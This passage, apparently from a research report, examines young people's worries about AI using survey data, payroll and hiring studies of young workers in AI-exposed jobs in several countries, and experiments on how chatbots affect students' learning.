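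In the same survey, 80% told Gallup that "AI designed to mainly complete tasks faster" was likely to make learning more difficult in the future (34% "very likely" and 46% "somewhat likely"). The wording invites a worried answer because it describes the tool as built for speed before mentioning harm to learning. The question also wasn't about the respondents' own learning, so the 42% is the better estimate of how many young people expect AI to damage their own minds. Route Fifty reports that 83% of the adults in the sample and 74% of the schoolchildren thought harm to learning was likely, so this is not mainly a worry of people still in school.

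RAND, an American research organisation, found higher and rapidly rising concern among students in its panel of young Americans, as Schwartz and Diliberti (2026) report in *More Students Use AI for Homework*. According to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, the share of middle school, high school and college students who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. Over the same months, the share who thought using AI for schoolwork harmed critical thinking rose from 54% to 67%.

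Among students who used AI, 60% thought so, compared with 78% of those who did not. If users and non-users had kept the same views, the 14-point rise in AI use would have lowered the overall share with this worry by about 2.5 points. Instead it rose by 13, so opinion must have shifted by about 15 points among students with the same AI habits.

RAND's result conflicts with Gallup's finding that concern about critical thinking barely changed in a year. The difference may come from the questions, since RAND asked about the effect of using AI for schoolwork and Gallup asked about AI's effect on people's lives. The samples also differed, with RAND's including younger children and leaving out young adults who were not studying.

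Unlike these surveys, Verasight's *MPSA 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026) can show whether the worry is stronger among the young than among other people, because Verasight asked 1,000 American adults of all ages about AI in May 2026. The company recruits its panel through random addresses, random text messages and online advertising.

| Verasight, May 2026, % | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
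| AI affects college students' critical thinking negatively | 63 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| AI affects college students' critical thinking positively | 27 | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| AI does not affect college students' critical thinking | 9 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| AI will cause widespread job losses within ten years | 66 | 70 | 66 | 69 |
| Disagree that AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 47 | 32 | 36 | 38 |
| AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations | 72 | 63 | 59 | 58 |
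| It is acceptable to use AI to write a family member's obituary | 18 | 32 | 43 | 40 |

Under-30s were the most likely to think that AI harms students' thinking, but not by much. If about 200 respondents were under 30, the 9-point gap between them and people aged 30 to 49 has a margin of error of about 9 points. The share who saw a positive effect was almost the same at every age. The main difference was that fewer young people thought AI had no effect, perhaps because more of them had seen students using it.

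Age made no real difference to expectations of widespread job losses either. Yet under-30s were clearly the most negative about the balance of AI's benefits and risks. Worries about jobs and thinking are therefore common among young Americans, but don't distinguish them much from older people. Age groups differed more on who profits from AI and on whether some uses are wrong in themselves. For example, 11% of under-30s thought it acceptable to make art with AI and sell it, compared with 22% of people aged 50 to 64. Annenberg's largest age gaps were on the environment and electricity bills, which also had little to do with careers or thinking.

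Still, the same answer can matter more to a young person. Damage to students' thinking may affect a 20-year-old personally, while for a 70-year-old it is a problem for grandchildren or the country. Verasight asked about college students and American workers in general, so its results do not measure this difference. Opinion polls also cannot establish whether AI weakens thinking, which requires experiments.

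### Why people use AI and dislike it

Young people use AI more than older people and are often more negative about it, but the young people who use it most are the least negative. In Gallup's figures, people who never used AI were 19% of the sample but more than a third of those it made angry. This partly explains the apparent contradiction, because many of the young people who are angry about AI are not the ones who use it heavily.

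Daily users of AI also became less positive about it. Gallup found that the share who felt excited fell by 18 points in a year, to 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11 points, to 38%. If daily users were 22% of the sample in both years, excitement among everyone else fell by about 13 points, from about 29% to 16%.

Anger, by contrast, did not change significantly among daily users, so most of the 9-point rise must have come from people who used AI less. If the share of daily users who felt angry did not change at all, the share among everyone else rose from about 23% to 35%. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, told Route Fifty that the heaviest users were angrier than the year before. The survey may have had too few daily users to confirm this. It included only about 350, and a rise of several points among them could easily fall short of statistical significance.

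Hrynowski's theory is that students near the end of their courses feel AI is taking the jobs they paid to train for. Heavy users could easily come to fear this, since a chatbot that writes a good essay for a student can presumably write a good report for an employer. SurveyMonkey's results for workers fit that explanation. Among those who used AI daily or weekly, 47% thought it would eventually replace at least a quarter of their tasks, compared with 28% of all workers. But 27% of these frequent users felt more secure in their jobs because of AI, while 24% felt less secure.

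Students may also use AI because they feel they have to. Gallup found that 52% of school pupils expected to need it in further education, up from 47%, and that 48% expected to need it in their careers. This pressure can keep students using AI after they lose enthusiasm for it, and may explain why 64% of students in SurveyMonkey's poll wanted companies to discourage AI use in junior positions.

Another reason is that AI is convenient even for people who think it is bad for them. In RAND's survey, 62% of students used AI for homework, and 60% of those thought it harmed critical thinking, which is 37% of all the students surveyed. In *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking*, Fowler reports a survey by the charity Common Sense Media in which 70% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 63% used it to get answers instead of working them out themselves.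 Jim Steyer, the charity's chief executive, argues in its *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* that students understand the threat to learning but find AI "too tempting and convenient". For these students, heavy use is one cause of the worry.

SurveyMonkey found that 72% of students had at some point avoided AI because of moral, privacy, accuracy or similar concerns. Environmental concerns had led 36% of students to avoid it, compared with 19% of workers. In Britain, King's College London found that members of Generation Z were more likely than Millennials and Baby Boomers to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use. In the Axios survey, 71% of young adults were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier, though people can become more comfortable using AI while growing more worried about how it will affect them.

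### Reasons from a list and reasons in people's own words

Almost all of these worries come from questions that named the worry first. Harvard's survey shows how much this can matter, because young people also said in their own words which national issue concerned them most. Harvard IOP's staff sorted the replies into categories, and AI was not one of them, although some categories had only 1% of the answers. Any mentions of AI must have gone under "other", which had 13%, or under a broader heading. Jobs and unemployment had 2%, yet 59% of the same people agreed that AI threatened their job prospects when the question mentioned it.

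The two results are compatible, since someone can worry about AI but worry more about prices, and the open question allowed only one main concern. The open question was also about the nation, while the question about job prospects was personal. Together they show that in late 2025 many young Americans would acknowledge worrying about AI, but very few would raise it first. AI has had much more public attention in 2026, so the open question might produce more mentions of it now.

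The choice of answers a survey offers can also change how many people report a worry. When Verasight asked American adults in August 2025 which of seven descriptions best fitted AI's impact on student learning, the most common answer was "reduces deep thinking", chosen by 23% (*A plurality of Americans say AI weakens students' deep thinking*, 2025). Nine months later, when the only choices were a positive effect, a negative effect or none, 57% said that AI affected students' critical thinking negatively. Some of the increase may be a real change of opinion, but in 2025 another 22% had chosen "promotes dependency" or "encourages tech overuse", and many of them would probably have picked "negatively" from the shorter list.

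Questions that let people tick several answers also make age groups harder to compare, because some groups tick more boxes. Verasight asked what people would think about if a company proposed a data centre in their community, and 51% of under-30s ticked job losses from AI or automation, compared with 38% of people aged 30 to 49. But the under-30s ticked more of nearly everything, averaging 2.9 considerations each, compared with 2.3 among people aged 30 to 49. Job losses made up a similar share of the ticks in both groups, at 18% for the under-30s and 17% for the older group.

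If Public First offered a list of worries, its tables could be checked in the same way. Young respondents might have chosen careers and independent thinking more often than older people because those worries were especially important to them, or because they ticked more boxes in general. Asking people to explain their view of AI in their own words, before showing them any list, would better test why young people are pessimistic.

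## Employment data on young workers

Payroll and hiring records can partly test young people's worry about their careers. In the United States and France, young people in the jobs where AI is most useful have fared worse since late 2022 than young people in other jobs. Older workers in the same jobs have been affected much less or not at all. Economists disagree about how much of the difference is due to AI, and the pattern doesn't appear in every country.

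### How the comparison works

An AI-exposed job is one in which AI could do or assist with a large share of the tasks. Studies of AI and employment usually begin by ranking occupations by exposure. One widely used American ranking comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), who broke each occupation down into its tasks. They counted a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, and as partly exposed if that would require extra software built on the model. An occupation's score is roughly

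$$\frac{\text{directly exposed tasks} + 0.5 \times \text{partly exposed tasks}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

An occupation with 20 tasks, 8 of them directly and 6 partly exposed, would score 0.55.

Employment in a job with a high exposure score could grow or shrink. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), explains that AI can replace workers but can also raise productivity and so increase demand for labour.

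The next step is to compare young and older workers, in jobs exposed to AI and in other jobs, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The figures in this table are invented.

| Invented labour market | Employed before | Employed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed jobs | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Young workers, other jobs | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |
| Older workers, exposed jobs | 4,000 | 4,160 | +4% |
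| Older workers, other jobs | 4,000 | 4,240 | +6% |

Young workers in exposed jobs did 15 points worse than young workers in other jobs. This comparison removes anything that affected all young workers equally. But older workers also did 2 points worse in exposed jobs than in other jobs, perhaps because the industries with those jobs were struggling. Subtracting that difference leaves

$$(-10 - 5) - (4 - 6) = -13$$

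Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 13 points lower than age or occupation alone would explain. This gap is an estimate of AI's effect only if nothing else lowered young people's employment in those jobs especially sharply.

The method can also make a change of jobs look like a loss of jobs. If exposed jobs and other jobs each employed 1,000 young people, and 50 took other jobs instead of exposed ones, employment would fall by 5% in exposed jobs and rise by 5% in the others. The gap would be 10 points, although the same number of young people would have work.

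### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford University study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses payroll records from ADP, whose client firms employ over 26 million American workers. The researchers followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees each month. They matched job titles to occupations and divided these into fifths by exposure to AI.

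Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. The study's headline figure is how far employment in the exposed jobs fell short of keeping pace with the others:

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

The 19% is therefore a shortfall relative to young workers in less exposed jobs, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample in November 2022, about 570 were in the more exposed jobs and 430 in the others. By June 2026, there were about 507 in the more exposed jobs and 473 in the others, or 980 in total. If employment in the more exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as in the others, those jobs would have had about 120 more young workers.

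Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Overall employment also rose, by about 6% across the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change among them has little effect on the total.

The gap has grown. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of the study, puts it at 15% in July 2025. On the same measure, it was 19% a year later.

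Reduced hiring accounts for the gap. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. If firms had been replacing their young staff with AI, departures from exposed jobs should have risen relative to departures from other jobs. Base pay differed little between exposed and other jobs, although the data exclude bonuses, overtime and shares.

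The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on the work tasks people bring to its AI model, Claude, and on whether they hand over the task or use Claude to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by their share of handed-over tasks. For each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) that this share was higher, they found that employment fell by about 10% among 22-to-25-year-olds and about 4% among 26-to-30-year-olds, with no clear effect among people over 40. Employment among the young was not lower in occupations where Claude assisted workers with a higher share of tasks.

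State data are consistent with this pattern. In the states with the heaviest use of Claude relative to their workforce, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%. The decline was smallest in the states with the lightest use. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of occupations because the states also differ in their industries.

The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a much smaller gap than ADP's payroll data, which is a serious reason for caution. From 2022 to 2024, employment of the youngest workers at ADP's client firms grew 13.2 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the difference was 2.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, with 23 points in the payroll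 data and 21 in the survey. They differ on education, health and public administration, where employment in exposed jobs grew 7 points less than in unexposed jobs in the payroll data but 25 points more in the survey.

Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this difference. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm and have more AI-exposed jobs, and young people may have found work at firms outside the sample. There is therefore good evidence of a large shortfall in office-based industries, but the 19% figure does not apply to all young Americans.

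A study of recent graduates by the economists Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu was more reassuring. It found no evidence of a significant, widespread reduction in graduate hiring, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA devait frapper durement les jeunes diplômés* (2026), an automated news summary. Both results can be true, because a graduate who takes a less exposed job instead of becoming a junior programmer still counts as employed in a study of graduates, but lowers the employment measured in a study of exposed jobs.

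### Hiring and headcount in France

French records show a similar fall in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, compared hiring and departures across more than 1,500 occupations, using administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, a language model scored each occupation's exposure based on its tasks and the expertise, physical presence and human contact they required. Translators, interpreters, journalists and word-processing operators were among the most exposed.

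| Workers aged 21 to 29, change since November 2022 | Most exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

The gap in hiring was 20.8 points for this age group. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the gap was smaller for older workers, which is consistent with the change mainly affecting people at the start of their careers.

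Le Monde Informatique reports about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the most exposed occupations. AI would not account for all of them. If that figure covers the whole 28.3% fall, hiring in these occupations would have dropped by about 20,000 even at the rate of decline seen in the least exposed jobs, which leaves about 55,000 unexplained.

Hiring can fall this much with little effect on the number of people employed. Suppose that 100 young people a year used to join an exposed occupation and 100 used to leave. After the changes in the table, about 72 would join and 77 would leave. The occupation would lose only 5 young workers a year, but it would have 28 fewer openings.

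This helps to explain why the Banque de France's *Generative AI* found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. That result covers employees of all ages, so it would also not show a shift from younger to older staff. The hiring figures cover only permanent contracts, and some of the young people who did not get one may have found temporary work instead.

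French employers expect AI to affect jobs more in the future than it does now. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

Women hold nearly 63% of the 4.5 million jobs most exposed to AI in France, compared with 49.5% of all jobs, according to *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026). Accounting, administrative and secretarial workers are the most exposed. In the American payroll data, employment fell more steeply among young women than among young men. Young women in the Harvard poll were also more pessimistic than young men about AI and their careers, and these figures suggest that their pessimism has some basis in the labour market.

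### Canada, the Nordic countries and Britain

Canadian evidence is more mixed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI. This doesn't by itself contradict the American study, which also found overall growth in exposed jobs. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports, also from Statistics Canada, that almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI saw no change in their number of employees. But the French figures show that a firm can keep the same number of employees and still offer far fewer first jobs.

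The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had increasing difficulty finding jobs compared with those in less exposed occupations. The rates at which people lost or left jobs stayed about the same in both groups. This matches the American and French pattern of reduced hiring without more layoffs, but the comparison begins three years before ChatGPT, so it may include effects of the pandemic.

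Studies in Sweden and Norway, neighbouring countries with similar economies, have produced different results. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people in Sweden are finding it harder to get jobs in fields related to AI, while employment among older workers is rising. In Norway, researchers used three methods to compare young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after it became widely available. They found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

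The Norwegian result matters because 35% of workers there used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average of 15%. If AI use alone reduced junior hiring, the drop should have appeared in Norway before most other countries. Employers' response to AI may depend on the state of the economy or on how costly it is to dismiss staff, but the Norwegian findings don't confirm either explanation.

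Public First probably surveyed British adults, but none of these results is for Britain. Office jobs exposed to AI make up a large share of British employment, so a fall in junior hiring like the French one would affect many young people. Most employers in the King's College London survey expected deep cuts in entry-level office jobs, but this doesn't show that they have already made any.

### Firms that adopt AI

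Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, whether or not the employer uses it. In 2025, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum of Harvard University instead compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not, using résumés and job adverts covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to integrate AI into its work. AI World reports that junior hiring at adopters slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment continued to grow.

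This is closer to a direct test, but firms that adopt AI early are unusual in other ways. Many may be technology firms that hired too many juniors during the pandemic and would have cut back anyway. The timing is also surprisingly early, since few firms had reorganised their work around AI in the first months of 2023. Some may therefore have reduced hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

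Start-ups built around AI may need even fewer junior staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite *AI-Native Firms* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, among recent evidence that these companies may have leaner, more technical and more senior workforces. If they take business from older firms, entry-level jobs could decline even if no existing employer changed its hiring policy. The payroll study's data include few very small firms, so it would largely miss this decline.

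### Interest rates, over-hiring and weak demand

Several other changes around 2022 could have reduced junior hiring in the same occupations. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When borrowing costs more, firms tend to cut hiring first, which hurts people who don't yet have a job. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the Stanford diagnosis flawed and suggested interest rates as an alternative explanation.

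Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations similar in the relevant respect. The table uses data from a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018, and shows the change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Occupations made comparable by | Ages 22–25, points | 95% range | Ages 35–40, points |
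|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 | +0.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 | −1.1 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 | +1.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 | +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 | +1.4 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the employment gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

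Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because adjusting for it halves the estimate and the uncertainty range then includes zero. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so anything that has reduced demand for young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. But the adjustment could also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that a degree teaches. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range, here about 9 to 18 points.

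The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. In these occupations, young people's employment fell where exposure to AI was highest and grew where it was lowest, so poorer university education can't easily explain the gap.

The effects of remote work are hard to separate from those of AI because the same jobs are suited to both. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that in France, too, the jobs most open to remote work are the easiest to automate. New employees may be harder to train remotely, which would give firms a reason to prefer experienced staff. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) used online profiles and job adverts and found that the link between AI exposure and junior employment weakened considerably after accounting for remote work. The link weakened only slightly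 in the payroll data, even when Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible, so the disagreement seems to come more from the data than the method.

Firms also hired heavily during the pandemic, and some of the later decline was a return to normal. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. That gain was gone by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen about 17 points further. Over-hiring does not explain why relative employment kept falling for more than three years after returning to its old level. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations.

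The French result is more open to this objection because the published comparison starts in November 2022. If hiring in exposed jobs was unusually high then, part of the 28% fall was a return to normal. The records go back to January 2019, so comparing current hiring with hiring before the pandemic would show whether it was.

The last major alternative explanation is that employers are hiring less, which hurts newcomers more than people who already have jobs, with or without AI. Jobs exposed to AI could be hit harder because many require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, when hiring is weak. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at workers aged 18 to 21 and at jobs that don't require a degree. They found a similar gap in both, although the figures for 18-to-21-year-olds were less stable.

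A generally weak job market is clearly part of the problem. In France, permanent hiring of young people fell by 7.5% even in the jobs least exposed to AI. Örebro University attributes the overall fall in Swedish job adverts mainly to a weaker economy, but thinks AI is influencing who gets the remaining jobs. Mehdi and Frenette say it is unclear whether recent Canadian trends reflect AI, adjustment after the pandemic, rapid demographic change, trade tensions with the United States or some combination.

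*The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the decline in Canada's youth labour market since early 2023 was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in shops, restaurants and other places where a chatbot can do little of the work, so AI is a poor explanation for most of the rise in their unemployment. The youngest workers also seem to have fared worst in the euro area. The European Central Bank (2026) reports that unemployment among people aged 25 to 29 was almost the same in early 2026 (9.0%) as three years earlier (8.9%), while employment among younger workers had started to fall.

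### Losing a job and finding a first one

The records show little evidence that AI is already putting large numbers of young people out of work. In the United States and France, young workers in jobs exposed to AI have become less likely to leave them. One exception is a Californian study cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. In the Axios survey, 3% of young Americans said they had lost a job to AI, but the records show no matching national wave of job losses.

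There is much stronger evidence for the fear of not getting a first job. A 28% fall in permanent hiring can keep many graduates out of their chosen career, even if employers have as many staff as before. This also fits the polls, in which young Americans were more pessimistic than older people about job opportunities but less worried than people in their thirties and forties about losing their own jobs.

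The risk to young workers appears greatest in office jobs where people can hand whole tasks to AI, and smaller where AI assists someone who still does the work. Young Americans' employment in less exposed occupations grew by 10%, which suggests that AI will not close every career to newcomers.

Young people's worry is easier to justify than their blaming of AI. If weak demand is the main cause, hiring should recover with the economy, and there are signs of this in Canada. Business Data Lab (2026) reports that youth unemployment there fell from 14.6% in September 2025 to 12.6% in July 2026. In the United States, the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs kept widening over almost the same period, as one would expect if AI is at least partly responsible.

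## Experiments on AI, learning and independent thinking

Experiments support a limited version of the Politico report's other worry, about independent thinking. People who get a chatbot to do their work tend to learn less than people who do it themselves, but students can learn more with AI when it explains things or holds back the answer. No experiment has run long enough to show whether AI weakens people's thinking in general.

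### Doing a task and learning from it

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), a paper on when students should get access to AI, explains that it can help or harm learning. People can hold only a little in mind at once, so a tool that takes over part of a problem leaves more attention for the rest. But a driver who follows GPS directions pays less attention to the route and learns less about the area.

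Calculators are a reassuring precedent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. The comparison has limits, because a student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can make that decision too.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skills, distinguishes between offloading a task and offloading practice. An experienced accountant who lets AI draft a report loses little, but a trainee who does the same misses a chance to learn how to write one. Young people in particular therefore have a reason to worry, since they have more left to learn.

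Psychologists separate performance, which is how well people do a task at the time, from learning, which is what they can still do later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that this distinction is much older than chatbots. AI clearly helps performance. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) in which programming students with AI finished tasks faster and scored higher on them. The evidence on what they learned is more mixed.

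To measure learning, researchers let a random group practise with AI, then take it away and test everyone. They usually report the effect in standard deviations (SD):

$$\frac{\text{average score with AI} - \text{average score without AI}}{\text{standard deviation of scores without AI}}$$

An effect of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about eighth above the middle.

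### Chatbots that give the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then took a closed-book exam with similar problems.

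Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a simple chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions and told to offer hints instead of answers. The results in this table come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each AI group's score is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect.

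| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower on the exam than students with textbooks. News reports usually quote this as a 17% fall, and it equals about 0.19 standard deviations. The true loss could plausibly be from 1 to 10 points. Students with GPT Tutor avoided the loss, but they learned no more than the textbook group despite scoring more than twice as well during practice.

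Students' most frequent message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", which suggests that they skipped the practice. GPT Base was right only about half the time, so its mistakes might also have misled them. But Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that students did worse on exam problems resembling those where it made reasoning errors, by far its most common kind of error. Today's models make far fewer mistakes, which gives students even less reason to work through a problem themselves.

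*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a larger loss among 52 experienced programmers. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Average scores were about 50% for those who had used AI and 65% for those who hadn't, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The AI group was not significantly faster.

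The difference was 0.74 SD, but with 26 people in each group the true effect could be from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. The programmers without AI had their largest advantage on quiz questions about finding faults in code, so they probably learned from fixing their own mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant. The 12 who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another 12, who asked it about concepts or asked it to explain the code, averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But the participants chose their own approach, and better programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

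In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also makes people give up more easily. In their first experiment, people recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of these people could get answers from GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked without it.

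This comparison was not entirely fair because Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which AI could solve for weak participants. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, the researchers screened both groups equally, using a test taken before the AI became available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% with AI and 77% without). People with AI skipped 10% of problems and people without it skipped 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. AI therefore seems to have lowered performance, but the evidence that it made people give up is weak.

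Within the second experiment's AI group, people who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, people who asked for hints solved 76%, and people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%. This last group had practised in much the same way as the group without AI but did 12 points better, probably because they were more able or more motivated. Similar differences may explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

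Online experiments also depend on participants following the rules. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. For the main study, they changed recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other AI, but some may have ignored the request.

### Changing how students use AI

Researchers can avoid self-selection by giving everyone the same AI and randomly steering some people towards using it to learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, identified six such experiments. The steering methods included making the AI withhold answers and requiring students to take notes. Steering raised later unaided scores in four of the six experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

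In the fifth experiment, students with a structured tutor learned no more than students with ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results. How people use AI therefore affects what they learn, but telling them to use it well may not be enough. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, also concludes that general chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without safeguards.

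### Experiments in which students learned more

The strongest result in AI's favour comes from a physics course at Harvard. The university's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the study, led by the course's teachers, Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller. In autumn 2023, 194 students each had one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in class, in consecutive weeks, with half starting with the tutor and half with the class.

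The classroom lesson used active learning, in which students work on problems in groups with help from an instructor, rather than an ordinary lecture. The average test score was 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. According to the preliminary analysis, students gained about twice as much from the AI lesson, which implies that their average score beforehand was about 2.8.

Kestin and Miller wrote detailed instructions for the tutor. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that the tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Students could also work at their own pace, unlike in class, so some of the gain may have come from that rather than from AI. The experiment shows that a carefully designed tutor can teach new material well, but not that students learn more with the chatbots they normally use.

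Contractor and Reyes tested ordinary ChatGPT and also found a benefit. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed about half the students to use AI, and about 70% of those did.

Students with access to AI then scored 7.2 points higher on an unaided test than those without it, who averaged 56%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the benefit may not have lasted. The essays they wrote without AI in that second session were also better by 0.24 standard deviations, but this could also be due to chance.

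Cheating may account for some of the first result. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later.

About 9% of the students who used AI, or roughly six people, had it do the work for them. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. That advantage had disappeared a week later, when they had to write on their own.

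Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier trials in which students studied with or without AI, then took a test without it. On average, studying with AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.29. The table shows some of these trials.

| Subject and place | Students | Time with AI | Effect on unaided test, SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | 8 weeks | +0.26 with a guided learning tool |
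| Mathematics, Turkey | 839 | 4 sessions | −0.19 with a chatbot, −0.01 with a tutor |
| Esperanto, Britain | 572 | One session | +0.04 with ChatGPT, −0.12 with ChatGPT and advice |
| Economics, Germany | 334 | One session | +0.34 with a tutor, +0.13 with delayed access to it |
| Programming, Germany | 275 | 90 minutes | −0.01 with ChatGPT, −0.07 with a tutor |
| Dental surgery, China | 187 | 1 week | +0.67 with ChatGPT and videos |

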